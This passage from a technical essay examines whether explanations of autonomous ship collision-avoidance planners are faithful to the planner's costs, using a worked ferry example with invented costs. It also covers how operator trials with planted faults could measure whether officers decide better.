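To match the planner, the software has to take both parts from the ship and moment that set the maximum. The parts are then 20 and 0 for A and 18 and 10 for B, which correctly shows that the rule penalty decided the choice. The template sentence "complies with the COLREGs" would still be false, because A breaks a rule with the second ship.

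Engineers can catch a bad split by comparing the sum of its components with the total the planner stored. The obvious split fails because it gives 30 for A, where the planner used 20. The check doesn't cover the wording, so the correct split with the false sentence would still pass.

The maximum also affects any calculation that leaves out a component. Without collision costs, the second ship sets the maximum and A has a value of 10, the same as B. Subtracting A's collision cost of 20 would wrongly give zero. The software therefore has to keep the costs for each vessel and moment, and take the maximum again.

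### A trajectory the ferry may never sail

At 12 knots, the ferry would cover 2.2 kilometres in six minutes, but its planner runs again after about 31 metres. Jose and colleagues acknowledge that their trajectories are immediate decision steps rather than long-term manoeuvres, but maintain that these trajectories give the best view of the system's current logic.

That is a fair defence if the question is why the planner chose this turn, since the planner compared the CPA of 1007 metres with the alternatives. That figure is a weaker answer to how close the ferry will pass, because the planner will decide 71 more times before it does.

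Juozapaitis and colleagues found an extreme case of cost and reward estimates that assume future moves that are never made. They trained software to move through a small grid containing gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster. One training method estimated each type of reward as though all later moves would pursue that type alone. From the square directly below the treasure, the software kept moving into a wall. Its estimates counted gold it could collect later if it did not end the game by taking the treasure, but it never went to collect the gold. The grid was small enough for the researchers to calculate the true values and measure the error in the estimates.

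Ship planners have a milder version of this problem, because later rounds of planning may change the course or speed that a candidate's cost assumes. The software can measure the difference by simulating the planner's later rounds until the closest approach. For the ferry, this takes 72 rounds of 52 candidates, or 3,744 simulated trajectories. If the ferry then passes at a noticeably different distance from 1007 metres, the display should show both figures, with 1007 metres as part of the reason for the turn and the simulated distance as the forecast. Even without this simulation, adding "if we hold this turn" makes the sentence more accurate.

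### Removing a reason

A direct way to test a reason is to remove the corresponding term from the cost function and see whether the planner still chooses the same trajectory. The table shows the results of this test for the ferry's four candidate trajectories, using invented costs.

| Component removed | Starboard 30° | Nominal trajectory | Port 15° | Half speed | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
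| None | 16 | 70 | 33 | 19 | Starboard 30° |
| Collision risk | 12 | 10 | 27 | 14 | Nominal trajectory |
| COLREGs | 16 | 60 | 13 | 19 | Port 15° |
| Course deviation | 7 | 70 | 28 | 19 | Starboard 30° |
| Speed deviation | 16 | 70 | 33 | 7 | Half speed |
| Change of command | 13 | 70 | 31 | 17 | Starboard 30° |

Without the COLREGs cost, the port turn has the lowest total cost, 13 against 16. Without the collision risk cost, holding course has the lowest, 10 against 12. The test therefore confirms that the rules determined which way the vessel turned and that collision risk determined whether it turned at all. It also confirms that the speed penalty ruled out slowing down.

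Researchers use similar tests on language models, removing the words that an explanation marks as important. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, describes a version that measures how much the model's confidence falls. The score is negative if confidence rises. For the ferry, the lead over an alternative can replace confidence as the measure. Removing course deviation raises the turn's lead over half speed from 3 to 12, so this component counted against the turn.

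The test removes a cost and checks whether the planner still chooses the same trajectory. If the planner chose from a list of candidate trajectories, the test needs only their stored costs. If it found the trajectory by solving an optimisation problem, it has to solve again, and may converge to a different local minimum for reasons unrelated to the removed cost.

The test misses reasons when either of two would have been enough on its own, as it does with two limits that require the same manoeuvre. In the 2016 formula, the rule penalty for a given vessel is a fixed amount, so holding course could well carry the same penalty of 20 as the port turn, instead of the 10 in the example. With that change, removing collision risk leaves the starboard turn at 12, half speed at 14, holding course at 20 and the port turn at 27. The ferry still turns to starboard, so collision risk appears to have made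 no difference. Removing only the COLREGs cost doesn't make holding course win either. It wins only when the software removes both, which brings its cost to zero.

A complementary test keeps one saving at a time, together with all the losses, and checks whether the planner would still choose the same trajectory. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an equivalent test for language software, in which researchers keep only the words that an explanation marks as important. The next table applies both tests to the ferry's turn, including the comparison with a 15-degree starboard turn from the earlier discussion of costs.

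| 30° turn compared with | Savings | Losses | Removing this saving reverses the order | This saving is enough alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding course (rule penalty 20) | Collision 56, COLREGs 20 | 12 | Neither | Either |
| Port 15° | COLREGs 20, collision 2 | 5 | COLREGs | COLREGs |
| Starboard 15° | Collision 6, COLREGs 5 | 9 | Either | Neither |

With both results, the software can choose between "either reason would have been enough" and "it took both reasons". Seven cost components give only 127 combinations to remove, so the software can test them all from stored costs.

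The timing of the test also matters, because the costs of changing command shift once the ferry has begun its turn. If the software then removes collision risk, the turn has a cost of 9 and holding course has a cost of 13, with the original rule penalty of 10. If it removes the COLREGs cost, the turn has a cost of 13 and the port turn 16. The ferry keeps turning in both cases.

Removing the speed penalty is the only removal that still changes the choice, because half speed then has a cost of 10. An officer who asked a few seconds into the turn why the ferry was turning would read "keeps speed" and nothing about the other vessel. To explain the turn, the software has to run the test on the costs from the round in which the planner first chose it.

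### Stability between rounds

Jacovi and Goldberg note that many tests of faithfulness assume that, on similar inputs, a system makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation method is suspect if it gives different reasons for nearly identical inputs and decisions. They point out that such tests work better for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, since a proof would require checking an enormous number of inputs.

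The ferry's planner runs every five seconds and the traffic usually changes little between rounds, so comparing consecutive explanations is a natural way to test them. In the comparison with the 15-degree starboard turn, the largest-saving rule reports the 6 saved on collision risk rather than the 5 saved on the COLREGs. If the collision cost of the smaller turn drops slightly, from 10 to 8.8, the saving on collision risk falls to 4.8 and the reported reason switches to the COLREGs. The planner still chooses the same turn and still needs both savings to outweigh the losses of 9, so the explanation changes only because the software reports one saving and leaves out the other.

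An abrupt change in the stated reason can also reflect a real change in the costs. When another vessel's predicted track first comes within the distance at which the planner applies the rules, the full rule penalty applies at once. The collision risk factor also jumps from zero when a predicted distance falls below the safety distance. The test should compare the change in the stated reason with the change in the costs. If the reason has changed but the costs have barely moved, the fault is probably in the explanation method. If a cost has jumped, the officer should see what caused it.

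An explanation can also hide a change by staying the same. The screen would still show "Keeps speed" if the turn's lead over half speed shrank from 3 to 0.2. Jose and colleagues generated explanations only once per encounter, so they could not have observed either problem in their trials.

### Errors in the forecast

An explanation can accurately describe a calculation that rests on a wrong forecast. Johansen and colleagues suggest varying each vessel's predicted speed by 1 metre per second and its direction by 3 degrees either way. Including the original values, the three speeds and three directions give nine possible tracks for the other vessel. The table shows the CPA for the ferry's 30-degree turn against each track.

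| Other vessel's speed | Turned 3° towards the ferry | Predicted direction | Turned 3° away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s slower | 783 m | 854 m | 923 m |
| As predicted | 928 m | 1007 m | 1084 m |
| 1 m/s faster | 1050 m | 1135 m | 1219 m |

The explanation is that 30 degrees is the smallest listed turn to starboard that keeps 1000 metres clear. This is true in five of the nine versions. In the other four, the ferry would need to turn 45 degrees, which keeps it clear in all nine. Showing this result is more useful than a general warning that forecasts are uncertain, because the officer can see that a slower vessel is the main danger.

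Some planners consider varied forecasts of other vessels' movements when they choose a trajectory, and their explanations then have to include those forecasts. In one simulated crossing with several vessels, Johansen and colleagues added four varied forecasts for each vessel, and the ship stopped to let the others pass instead of steering between them. An explanation based only on the original forecast would leave out the possible forecast errors that made the ship stop.

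*On collision risk assessment for autonomous ships using scenario based mpc* (Tengesdal, 2020) presents a planner that estimates the probability of collision from the uncertainty in other vessels' positions and velocities, and penalises that probability. With a planner like this, passing 1000 metres from a well-tracked ship could receive a lower penalty than passing 1100 metres from a poorly tracked one. The CPA distance alone would again favour the wrong trajectory, so the explanation would have to mention the tracking.

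After an encounter, engineers can separate errors in the prediction from errors in the explanation. If the other vessel slowed by a knot and the ferry passed at 930 metres, they can still confirm from the stored costs that the explanation matched the calculation. They should then improve the prediction of other vessels and keep the explanation method unchanged.

### Explainers fitted from outside

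Software without access to a planner's costs can still change the inputs and record how the planner responds. Halilović and Krivić did this for a mobile robot in *Towards Fast Visual Explanations of Local Path Planning with LIME and GAN*. The robot's local planner adjusts the route around nearby obstacles, and they wanted to show which obstacles caused a deviation from the original route.

LIME divides a map of the robot's surroundings into segments, roughly one for each obstacle. It deletes different combinations of segments, runs the planner on each altered map and measures how far the new path deviates from the original route. It then fits a linear model in which each segment adds to or subtracts from the deviation. The display colours a segment green if it increased the deviation and red if it reduced it. For example, when a bin blocked one of two doorways, LIME attributed most of the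 detour to the bin and a smaller part to a box.

This method treats the planner as a black box, but it runs the real planner on every altered map, so the result is based on the planner's actual behaviour. However, the linear model explains only the size of the deviation, so it cannot explain why the robot went left if going right would have deviated just as much.

A linear model also assumes that each obstacle contributes independently. This assumption can fail when, for example, a ferry makes a 30-degree turn with two ships nearby. Either ship alone might have required the turn. Or the ferry might have been able to avoid the first ship by slowing down and the second by keeping its speed, and had to turn only because it could not do both.

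| Ships left on the map | Turn if either ship requires it | Turn if only the two together require it |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 30° | 30° |
| First only | 30° | 0° |
| Second only | 30° | 0° |
| Neither | 0° | 0° |
| **Contribution per ship in the linear model** | **15°** | **15°** |

If the model gives all four cases equal weight, it attributes 15 degrees of the turn to each ship in both situations. An officer would wrongly conclude that persuading one ship to move would halve the turn. It would leave the turn unchanged in the first situation and make it unnecessary in the second. LIME normally gives more weight to cases close to the real one, which would make the two results differ somewhat, but no sum of independent contributions can describe either situation correctly.

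The software can get the exact answer for the ferry's listing planner with less work than LIME requires by leaving a ship out of the stored costs. LIME makes more sense for a commercial planner whose manufacturer does not reveal the costs.

LIME also requires a deterministic planner, which always returns the same path for the same input. Otherwise, a change in the path might come from chance rather than from the missing obstacle. Halilović and Krivić therefore excluded planners that sample random paths. Speed was also a problem because the robot replanned every 200 milliseconds and LIME needed a new plan for every altered map.

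To save time, they trained a neural network on 240 pairs of maps and LIME explanations. It produced a similar picture in about 0.25 seconds without running the planner. They judged the results by eye and found some distortion, but considered the meaning intact. They could also have used their 60 test pairs to count how often the network and LIME gave an obstacle the same colour.

Halilović and Krivić note that the network assumes no particular planner. This is a weakness for faithfulness because the network's only inputs are the obstacles and the two paths, so two planners that chose the same path for different reasons would get the same explanation. Halilovic, in *Explainable Robot Navigation*, studies how explanations affect people's understanding, satisfaction and trust, but measuring these would not reveal that an explanation gave the wrong reason.

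The choice of inputs matters as much as the model. In the greenhouse example of Naagarajan and colleagues, LIME varied only the current readings, so its explanation omitted the forecast that made the controller act. Varying the forecast too might have revealed the cause. On a ship, the method of Halilović and Krivić would partly avoid this problem, because deleting a vessel also deletes its predicted track.

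Planners that learn from experience raise a different difficulty, even when engineers design them to be explainable. In *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance*, Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2024) consider that methods that repeatedly alter the inputs require too much computation for real-time use. They split the part of their system that evaluates actions into one score for reaching the waypoint and a separate score for each nearby ship, so an officer can see which ships the system rates as dangerous.

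But a different neural network chooses the rudder angle. Its training rewards high scores as well as smooth steering and small rudder movements. The scores therefore show what the steering network was trained to achieve, but not necessarily why it chose a particular angle. To check whether the scores explain its choices, engineers could count how often it picks the angle with the best score.

Language models can produce reasons with even less connection to the planner. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), a language model receives recent observations and the next waypoints from the route planner of a four-legged guide robot. It can report accurately that the robot will pass left of a chair, but it must infer why. The prompt in *Trust Through Transparency* (2025) instructs the model to end its description with "a random suitable rerouting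 phrase". The phrase may match what the robot does, but nothing in the prompt connects it to the planned route.

Engineers can compare all these explainers using a test from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which holds that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the system will do on related inputs. Two observers see a decision, one of them also sees the explanation, and both predict what the system would decide in a slightly different case. For the ferry, unlike "safer route", the explanation "30° clears the safety distance by 7 m" would help someone predict a larger turn if the other vessel slowed down.

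The related cases need careful selection because a wrong reason often predicts the right manoeuvre. "Rule 15 requires a turn to starboard" would correctly predict most of the ferry's turns in ordinary crossings, even if the real cause were the heavier penalty on port offsets. To find out which is the cause, the engineers would have to move the other vessel beyond the distance at which the planner applies the rules, or make the port and starboard penalties equal, and see which way the ferry turns.

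## Testing whether operators decide better

An explanation can match the planner's calculation exactly without improving the officer's decision. It improves decisions only if officers who read it approve more of the sound manoeuvres, or reject more of the faulty ones, than officers who see only the trajectory. Most experiments so far have measured other outcomes, such as satisfaction, understanding or willingness to follow advice.

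### Four officers and sixteen decisions

Jose and colleagues invited four mariners who held or had once held a deck officer's certificate at management level. In sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, each mariner imagined supervising a collision avoidance system on a ferry route in calm weather. The simulated vessel was a highly manoeuvrable eight-metre boat with a top speed of about 34 knots.

For each encounter, the officer watched a video that began some time before the planner's manoeuvre, then wrote down whether they would accept or decline it. They could pause and rewind the video, although the researchers reminded them that the situation was time-critical.

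| Trial | Encounter | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | One vessel, head-on in one trial and crossing in the other | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| 3 | Two vessels, both head-on | 1 of 4 | 3 |
| 4 | Two crossing vessels, one with the right to stand on and one that had to give way | 3 of 4 | 1 |

The officers then answered six questions on a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 was neutral. They rated the explanations favourably overall, and as a help in supervising the system and understanding its reasoning. They also rated having an alternative to the original route favourably. They were less sure that they had enough information to accept or decline a manoeuvre. The remaining question asked how explanations affected their ability to react quickly. The researchers took the answers as a sign of extra workload, though they did not measure workload itself.

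The three refusals in the third trial are poor evidence about the explanations. Those officers wanted to agree on a different manoeuvre with the other ships, and they could only do that by declining the proposal, however well they understood it.

One officer reported that comparing the alternatives made it easier to accept the proposal in that trial. This must have been the only officer who accepted that proposal, and the same officer also accepted the other three. This is the study's clearest case of an explanation influencing a decision, but nobody established whether the decision was right.

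The officers' comments suggest that the benefit of explanations depends on the encounter. One officer needed only the drawn trajectory in the first trial, while another expected explanations to help in encounters with several ships. One thought they would be more useful on large, heavy vessels, which respond slowly and where each choice matters more. The objection to alternatives with reduced speed also matters for testing, because if officers would never consider the alternative on the screen, a trial may find no benefit even though a better alternative would have helped.

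Jose and colleagues conclude that contrastive explanations are "an effective and satisfactory method" of supporting supervision. The ratings support "satisfactory", though the researchers caution that people may have liked the explanations partly because they were new. The study could not show that the explanations were effective, because it had no condition without them for comparison. The researchers also did not score any decision as right or wrong, and they acknowledge that further work is needed on whether explanations help officers judge a proposal.

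Four people are also too few to reveal many problems. If a third of all officers misread a certain kind of sentence, there would be a 20% chance that none of the four would misread it.

### Understanding more, but more slowly

*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* reports a larger experiment by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in which 34 navigators interpreted information from an autonomous collision and grounding avoidance system. The experiment used sixteen traffic situations and four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. The situations also varied in complexity. In their earlier plan for the experiment, van de Merwe and colleagues called a situation simple if nothing limited the ship's avoidance manoeuvre and complex if something did.

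More transparency improved situation awareness without adding to mental workload. Complex traffic reduced awareness, raised workload and lengthened comprehension time at every level of transparency, but transparency cancelled its effect on comprehension, the second level of situation awareness. Navigators therefore understood the system's reasoning even in difficult traffic. This is consistent with the expectation of the officer who thought explanations would help most with several ships.

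However, navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display included its reasoning, and van de Merwe and colleagues advise care in time-critical applications. The delay is probably acceptable on a ferry with six minutes to spare. But the small boat in the four-officer study covers a kilometre in about a minute at full speed, so the time spent reading an explanation there could outweigh its benefit.

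The navigators' task was to interpret the system, and better understanding does not guarantee better decisions. The passive decisions that Madsen and colleagues observed suggest that an operator could approve the planner's proposal because they followed its reasoning closely, without checking the traffic.

Other research gives little reason to expect the same result everywhere. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* found some signs that transparency improves situation awareness, but results varied with the implementation and the measures used. In plant operation, *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports benefits in two experiments with automation of individual components, but not in a third, where the automation carried out whole procedures. A planner that proposes a complete manoeuvre is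 arguably closer to the third experiment.

### An aid that was sometimes wrong

An experiment can test whether people catch bad advice only if it includes some. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) gives the full account of the collision avoidance experiment first published as *When Transparency Fails*. The participants were 56 psychology undergraduates working online at their own computers. Each went through 40 encounters, each involving one other ship, and in 32 of them an aid called Caskade recommended turning left or right. Participants could follow the recommendation or not, and could turn by 15 or 30 degrees but not change speed.

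Caskade was wrong in eight of the 32 encounters. Half of the participants also saw its confidence in each recommendation. Pharmer and colleagues scored right and wrong advice separately:

| | With confidence rating | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 76.2% | 74.5% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 60.6% | 51.3% |

The differences were 0.15 and 0.29 standard deviations. Neither was statistically significant, but the results do not rule out harm. Calculated from the published standard errors, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in acceptance of wrong advice runs from about 8 percentage points lower with the rating to about 26 points higher.

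These rates also show how hard the task was. If a good decision means accepting a correct recommendation or rejecting a wrong one, participants decided well about 67% of the time with the confidence rating and 68% without it. Accepting all 32 recommendations would have given 75%.

The confidence ratings may have failed because they varied so little. Caskade displayed a confidence of 65 to 69% on the hardest problems, where it was right 58% of the time, and 75 to 80% on the easiest, where it was always right. A participant who saw 78% could not tell from that number that the advice was safe to follow.

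When Caskade's advice was wrong, participants who followed it passed the other ship at 56 to 58 pixels on average, while those who rejected it passed at about 21. This is surprising, because following unsafe advice should have brought the ships closer together. Caskade evaluated manoeuvres by a combination of distance, efficiency and the collision regulations, so its advice could be wrong overall without being wrong about distance. But a gap this large suggests that the "errors" were not the kind an officer most needs to catch.

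An earlier experiment in the same article came closer to explaining the aid's reasons. Its instructions told the 72 students that Caskade took the collision regulations into account. The students accepted 68% of the aid's wrong recommendations, compared with 85% in a study of a previous version that ignored the regulations. They also accepted 61% of its correct recommendations to turn left, which goes against the usual rule. Pharmer and colleagues present this as a rise from 48%, but their introduction gives the earlier figure as 63%, which would make it a slight fall. The aid's method also changed between the studies, so the instructions may not have caused the drop in accepted wrong recommendations.

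The experiments show why a questionnaire about trust cannot replace a record of decisions. In the later experiment, the correlation between a person's trust in the aid and how often they followed it was 0.59 with confidence ratings and 0.67 without, so trust accounted for only 35 to 45% of the variation in compliance.

### When more reasoning meant less checking

When operators stop checking a system because it usually works, human-factors researchers call it complacency. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied it in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, using a simulated convoy of three vehicles. A software agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes, and participants accepted or rejected each one while watching camera feeds for threats. The suggestions were right 66% of the time, and messages from a commander contained the information needed to spot the wrong ones.

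The first experiment divided 60 participants among three levels of transparency. At the lowest level, RoboLeader recommended a new route without giving a reason. At the middle level it gave the reason, and at the highest it also gave the time it had received the information behind the reason. Wright and colleagues measured complacency mainly by the number of wrong suggestions that participants accepted.

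Giving the reason reduced complacency. Adding the time of the information increased complacency again, and people performed worse and were worse at judging when to trust the agent. The researchers attribute this to ambiguity, since participants had to work out for themselves what the information's age meant for the decision.

In a second experiment, participants could see possible hazards on the suggested route as well as the current one. Giving the reason now had little effect on complacency, but the ambiguous extra layer still seemed to encourage it, and people decided faster. Wright (2016) compares the two experiments in *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* and finds that participants with more information about their surroundings rejected more suggestions, whatever the agent told them about its reasoning.

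For the ferry, this is a warning about how to state the age of the data, which an explanation ought to include. "Based on radar data 20 seconds old" resembles the layer that made people less careful. A message that gives the consequence, such as "if the other vessel has slowed since then, this turn may be too small", leaves the officer less to work out. The second experiment also suggests that adding reasons may help less when the display already has good traffic information.

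More reasoning does not always have this effect. In the experiment reported in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, an agent was wrong in three of every eight missions. Operators performed better as transparency increased, with no rise in workload or response time. Both lines of research concern people who supervise several vehicles rather than navigate one, so the results may not hold on a ship's bridge. They still show that a trial should test each added layer of an explanation, because each added sentence can make a design better or worse.

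### What mariners fear

Maritime professionals are aware of the risk. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) analysed 66 questionnaires from mariners and nautical students, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. Respondents were generally open to new technology. When asked about disadvantages, they mentioned faulty sensors, distraction, and above all junior officers who would rely on the assistant and never learn to judge traffic themselves. One wrote that the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself".

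The respondents assessed still images of a simple encounter and a more ambiguous one, first without the assistant and then with its decision and importance scores for speed and rudder. Their trust was practically the same after both encounters, and they mostly disagreed that the assistant had changed what they intended to do.

Neither answer shows whether the respondents would over-rely on such an assistant. Jirak and colleagues showed them only correct advice, and the respondents' own assessments largely agreed with the expected ones, so the assistant had little to change. Stable trust is reassuring only if the advice is equally good in both cases. A test of over-reliance must measure whether trust falls when the advice gets worse.

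### Two scores instead of one

Suppose a trial contains 20 proposals, of which 15 are sound and five are faulty. A single percentage of correct decisions can make a careless officer look better than a careful one:

| Officer | Sound proposals accepted | Faulty proposals rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 15 of 15 | 0 of 5 | 75% |
| Checks well | 13 of 15 | 4 of 5 | 85% |
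| Distrusts the planner | 9 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 70% |

The officer who accepts every proposal catches no faults but scores higher than the officer who catches every fault and takes over needlessly six times. Needless takeovers matter too, so the trial should report both how many sound proposals officers accept and how many faulty ones they reject.

Even two separate rates can mislead if an explanation merely makes people more suspicious. Suppose officers without explanations reject 50% of faulty proposals and 20% of sound ones, while officers with explanations reject 69% and 37%. They catch more faults, but only because they reject more of everything. Psychologists separate the two effects with a measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory:

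$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of faulty proposals that officers reject, and $F$ is the share of sound proposals that they reject. The function $z$ converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. An officer who cannot tell faulty proposals from sound ones has a $d'$ of zero, however suspicious they are. In the example, $d'$ is about 0.84 in both groups, so the explanations have not helped officers tell faulty proposals from sound ones.

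For the average rates in Pharmer and colleagues' experiment, the formula gives a $d'$ of about 0.44 with confidence ratings and 0.63 without. Chance could easily produce a difference of this size, but the results show no sign that the ratings helped. By comparison, the officer in the table who checks well has a $d'$ of about 1.95.

### Four faults to plant

The faults should cover the different ways a planner can go wrong, because any one explanation will help with only some of them. These examples use the ferry's encounter and the barge.

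| Fault | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed vessel | A kayak lies on the ferry's new course but is not among the tracked objects | The tracked objects on the chart, compared with the view outside |
| Wrong forecast | The planner assumes 12 knots, but the other vessel is making 6, so the turn gives a CPA of about 425 m instead of 1007 m | The stated assumption about speed |
| Bad weight | Collision risk counts for too little, so the planner proposes 15 degrees and a CPA of about 610 m | The margin against the 1000 m safety distance |
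| Poor local minimum | The solver takes the ship through a narrow gap between the barge and a shoal, although the other side is open | A message that the planner searched only one side |

A contrastive explanation should help the officer most in detecting the bad weight, because it can show that a larger turn would have kept the ferry outside the safety distance. It cannot reveal the kayak, which is missing from the evaluation of both trajectories. It could even make the officer less likely to notice the kayak, by giving them something convincing to read when they should be looking out of the window. If explanations raised detection of bad weights by 20 percentage points and lowered detection of missed vessels by the same amount, an average over all faults would show no effect, so researchers should publish the result for each fault.

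Every planted fault must also lead to a clearly worse outcome than the manoeuvre the planner would otherwise have chosen. Researchers can check this before the trial by simulating both manoeuvres to the end, which would have exposed the puzzling distances in the Caskade experiment. The 100-metre pass around the barge would not qualify, because an officer could reasonably accept an extra 40 metres of detour. A slightly high penalty on slowing down would not qualify either, because it produces a turn that some navigators prefer. Testing the local-minimum fault requires a planner that solves for its trajectory instead of choosing from a list.

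The sound proposals need to be chosen just as carefully. If they are all textbook turns to starboard, officers can recognise them from the drawn track and the explanation adds nothing. Some should look odd but be right, such as the early turn to port that Johansen and colleagues' planner made to keep clear of shallow water. Explanations may be most useful in such cases, by preventing a needless takeover.

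A panel of experienced navigators should classify the proposals before the trial and discard those on which they disagree. Jose and colleagues' third encounter would probably have been discarded. Officers should also be able to call the other ship before they decide, with someone playing its crew, so that wanting to talk to it first is not counted as rejecting the proposal.

### Conditions, time and numbers

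The test needs at least three groups of operators. The first sees the traffic and the proposed trajectory, the second also sees the alternative trajectory, and the third sees all of this plus a sentence giving the reason for the choice. Without the second group, any improvement in the third could be due to the alternative trajectory rather than the sentence. Assigning operators to groups at random and showing every group the same encounters would rule out most other explanations for a difference between groups.

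The encounters should run in real time, without pauses, and the researchers should record how long each decision takes. Catching more faults doesn't help if reading the explanation delays officers until the proposed turn no longer works. The simulation should therefore continue after the decision, to measure how close the ships come when an officer approves late or takes over. Giving officers other work, such as a second ship to watch, would show whether the explanation distracts them from it.

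Officers in a trial must also have a reason to care about the outcome. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* describes an experiment in which participants assigned unmanned vehicles to missions with the help of an imperfect aid. They could pay to check its advice with a calculator. When more money depended on a decision, they checked more often and were more likely to reject wrong advice. A trial with nothing at stake could therefore make officers look more complacent than they are at sea.

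A test with five faults in 20 proposals would probably overstate how many faults officers catch in service. Officers in the test soon learn to expect faults, whereas a planner fit for service would rarely be wrong, and Endsley's automation conundrum suggests that people check a system less as it becomes more reliable.

Making faults rarer makes the trial much larger. Suppose explanations raise the share of faults that officers catch from 50% to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

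$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.3}{0.2^2} \approx 90$$

decisions about faulty proposals. With five faults per officer, that is 18 officers in each group if every decision is independent. It rises to about 33 if the decisions of the same officer have a correlation of 0.2, because a careful officer tends to be careful each time. With only one fault per officer, as in a realistic watch where nearly every proposal is sound, each group needs about 90 officers. Comparing three groups would then take some 270, almost eight times as many navigators as took part in van de Merwe and colleagues' experiment.

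A practical compromise is to run the version with five faults first. If explanations don't help officers who are expecting faults, they are unlikely to help officers who aren't. If they do help, researchers can repeat the trial with rare faults, comparing only the explanation that worked best with no explanation.
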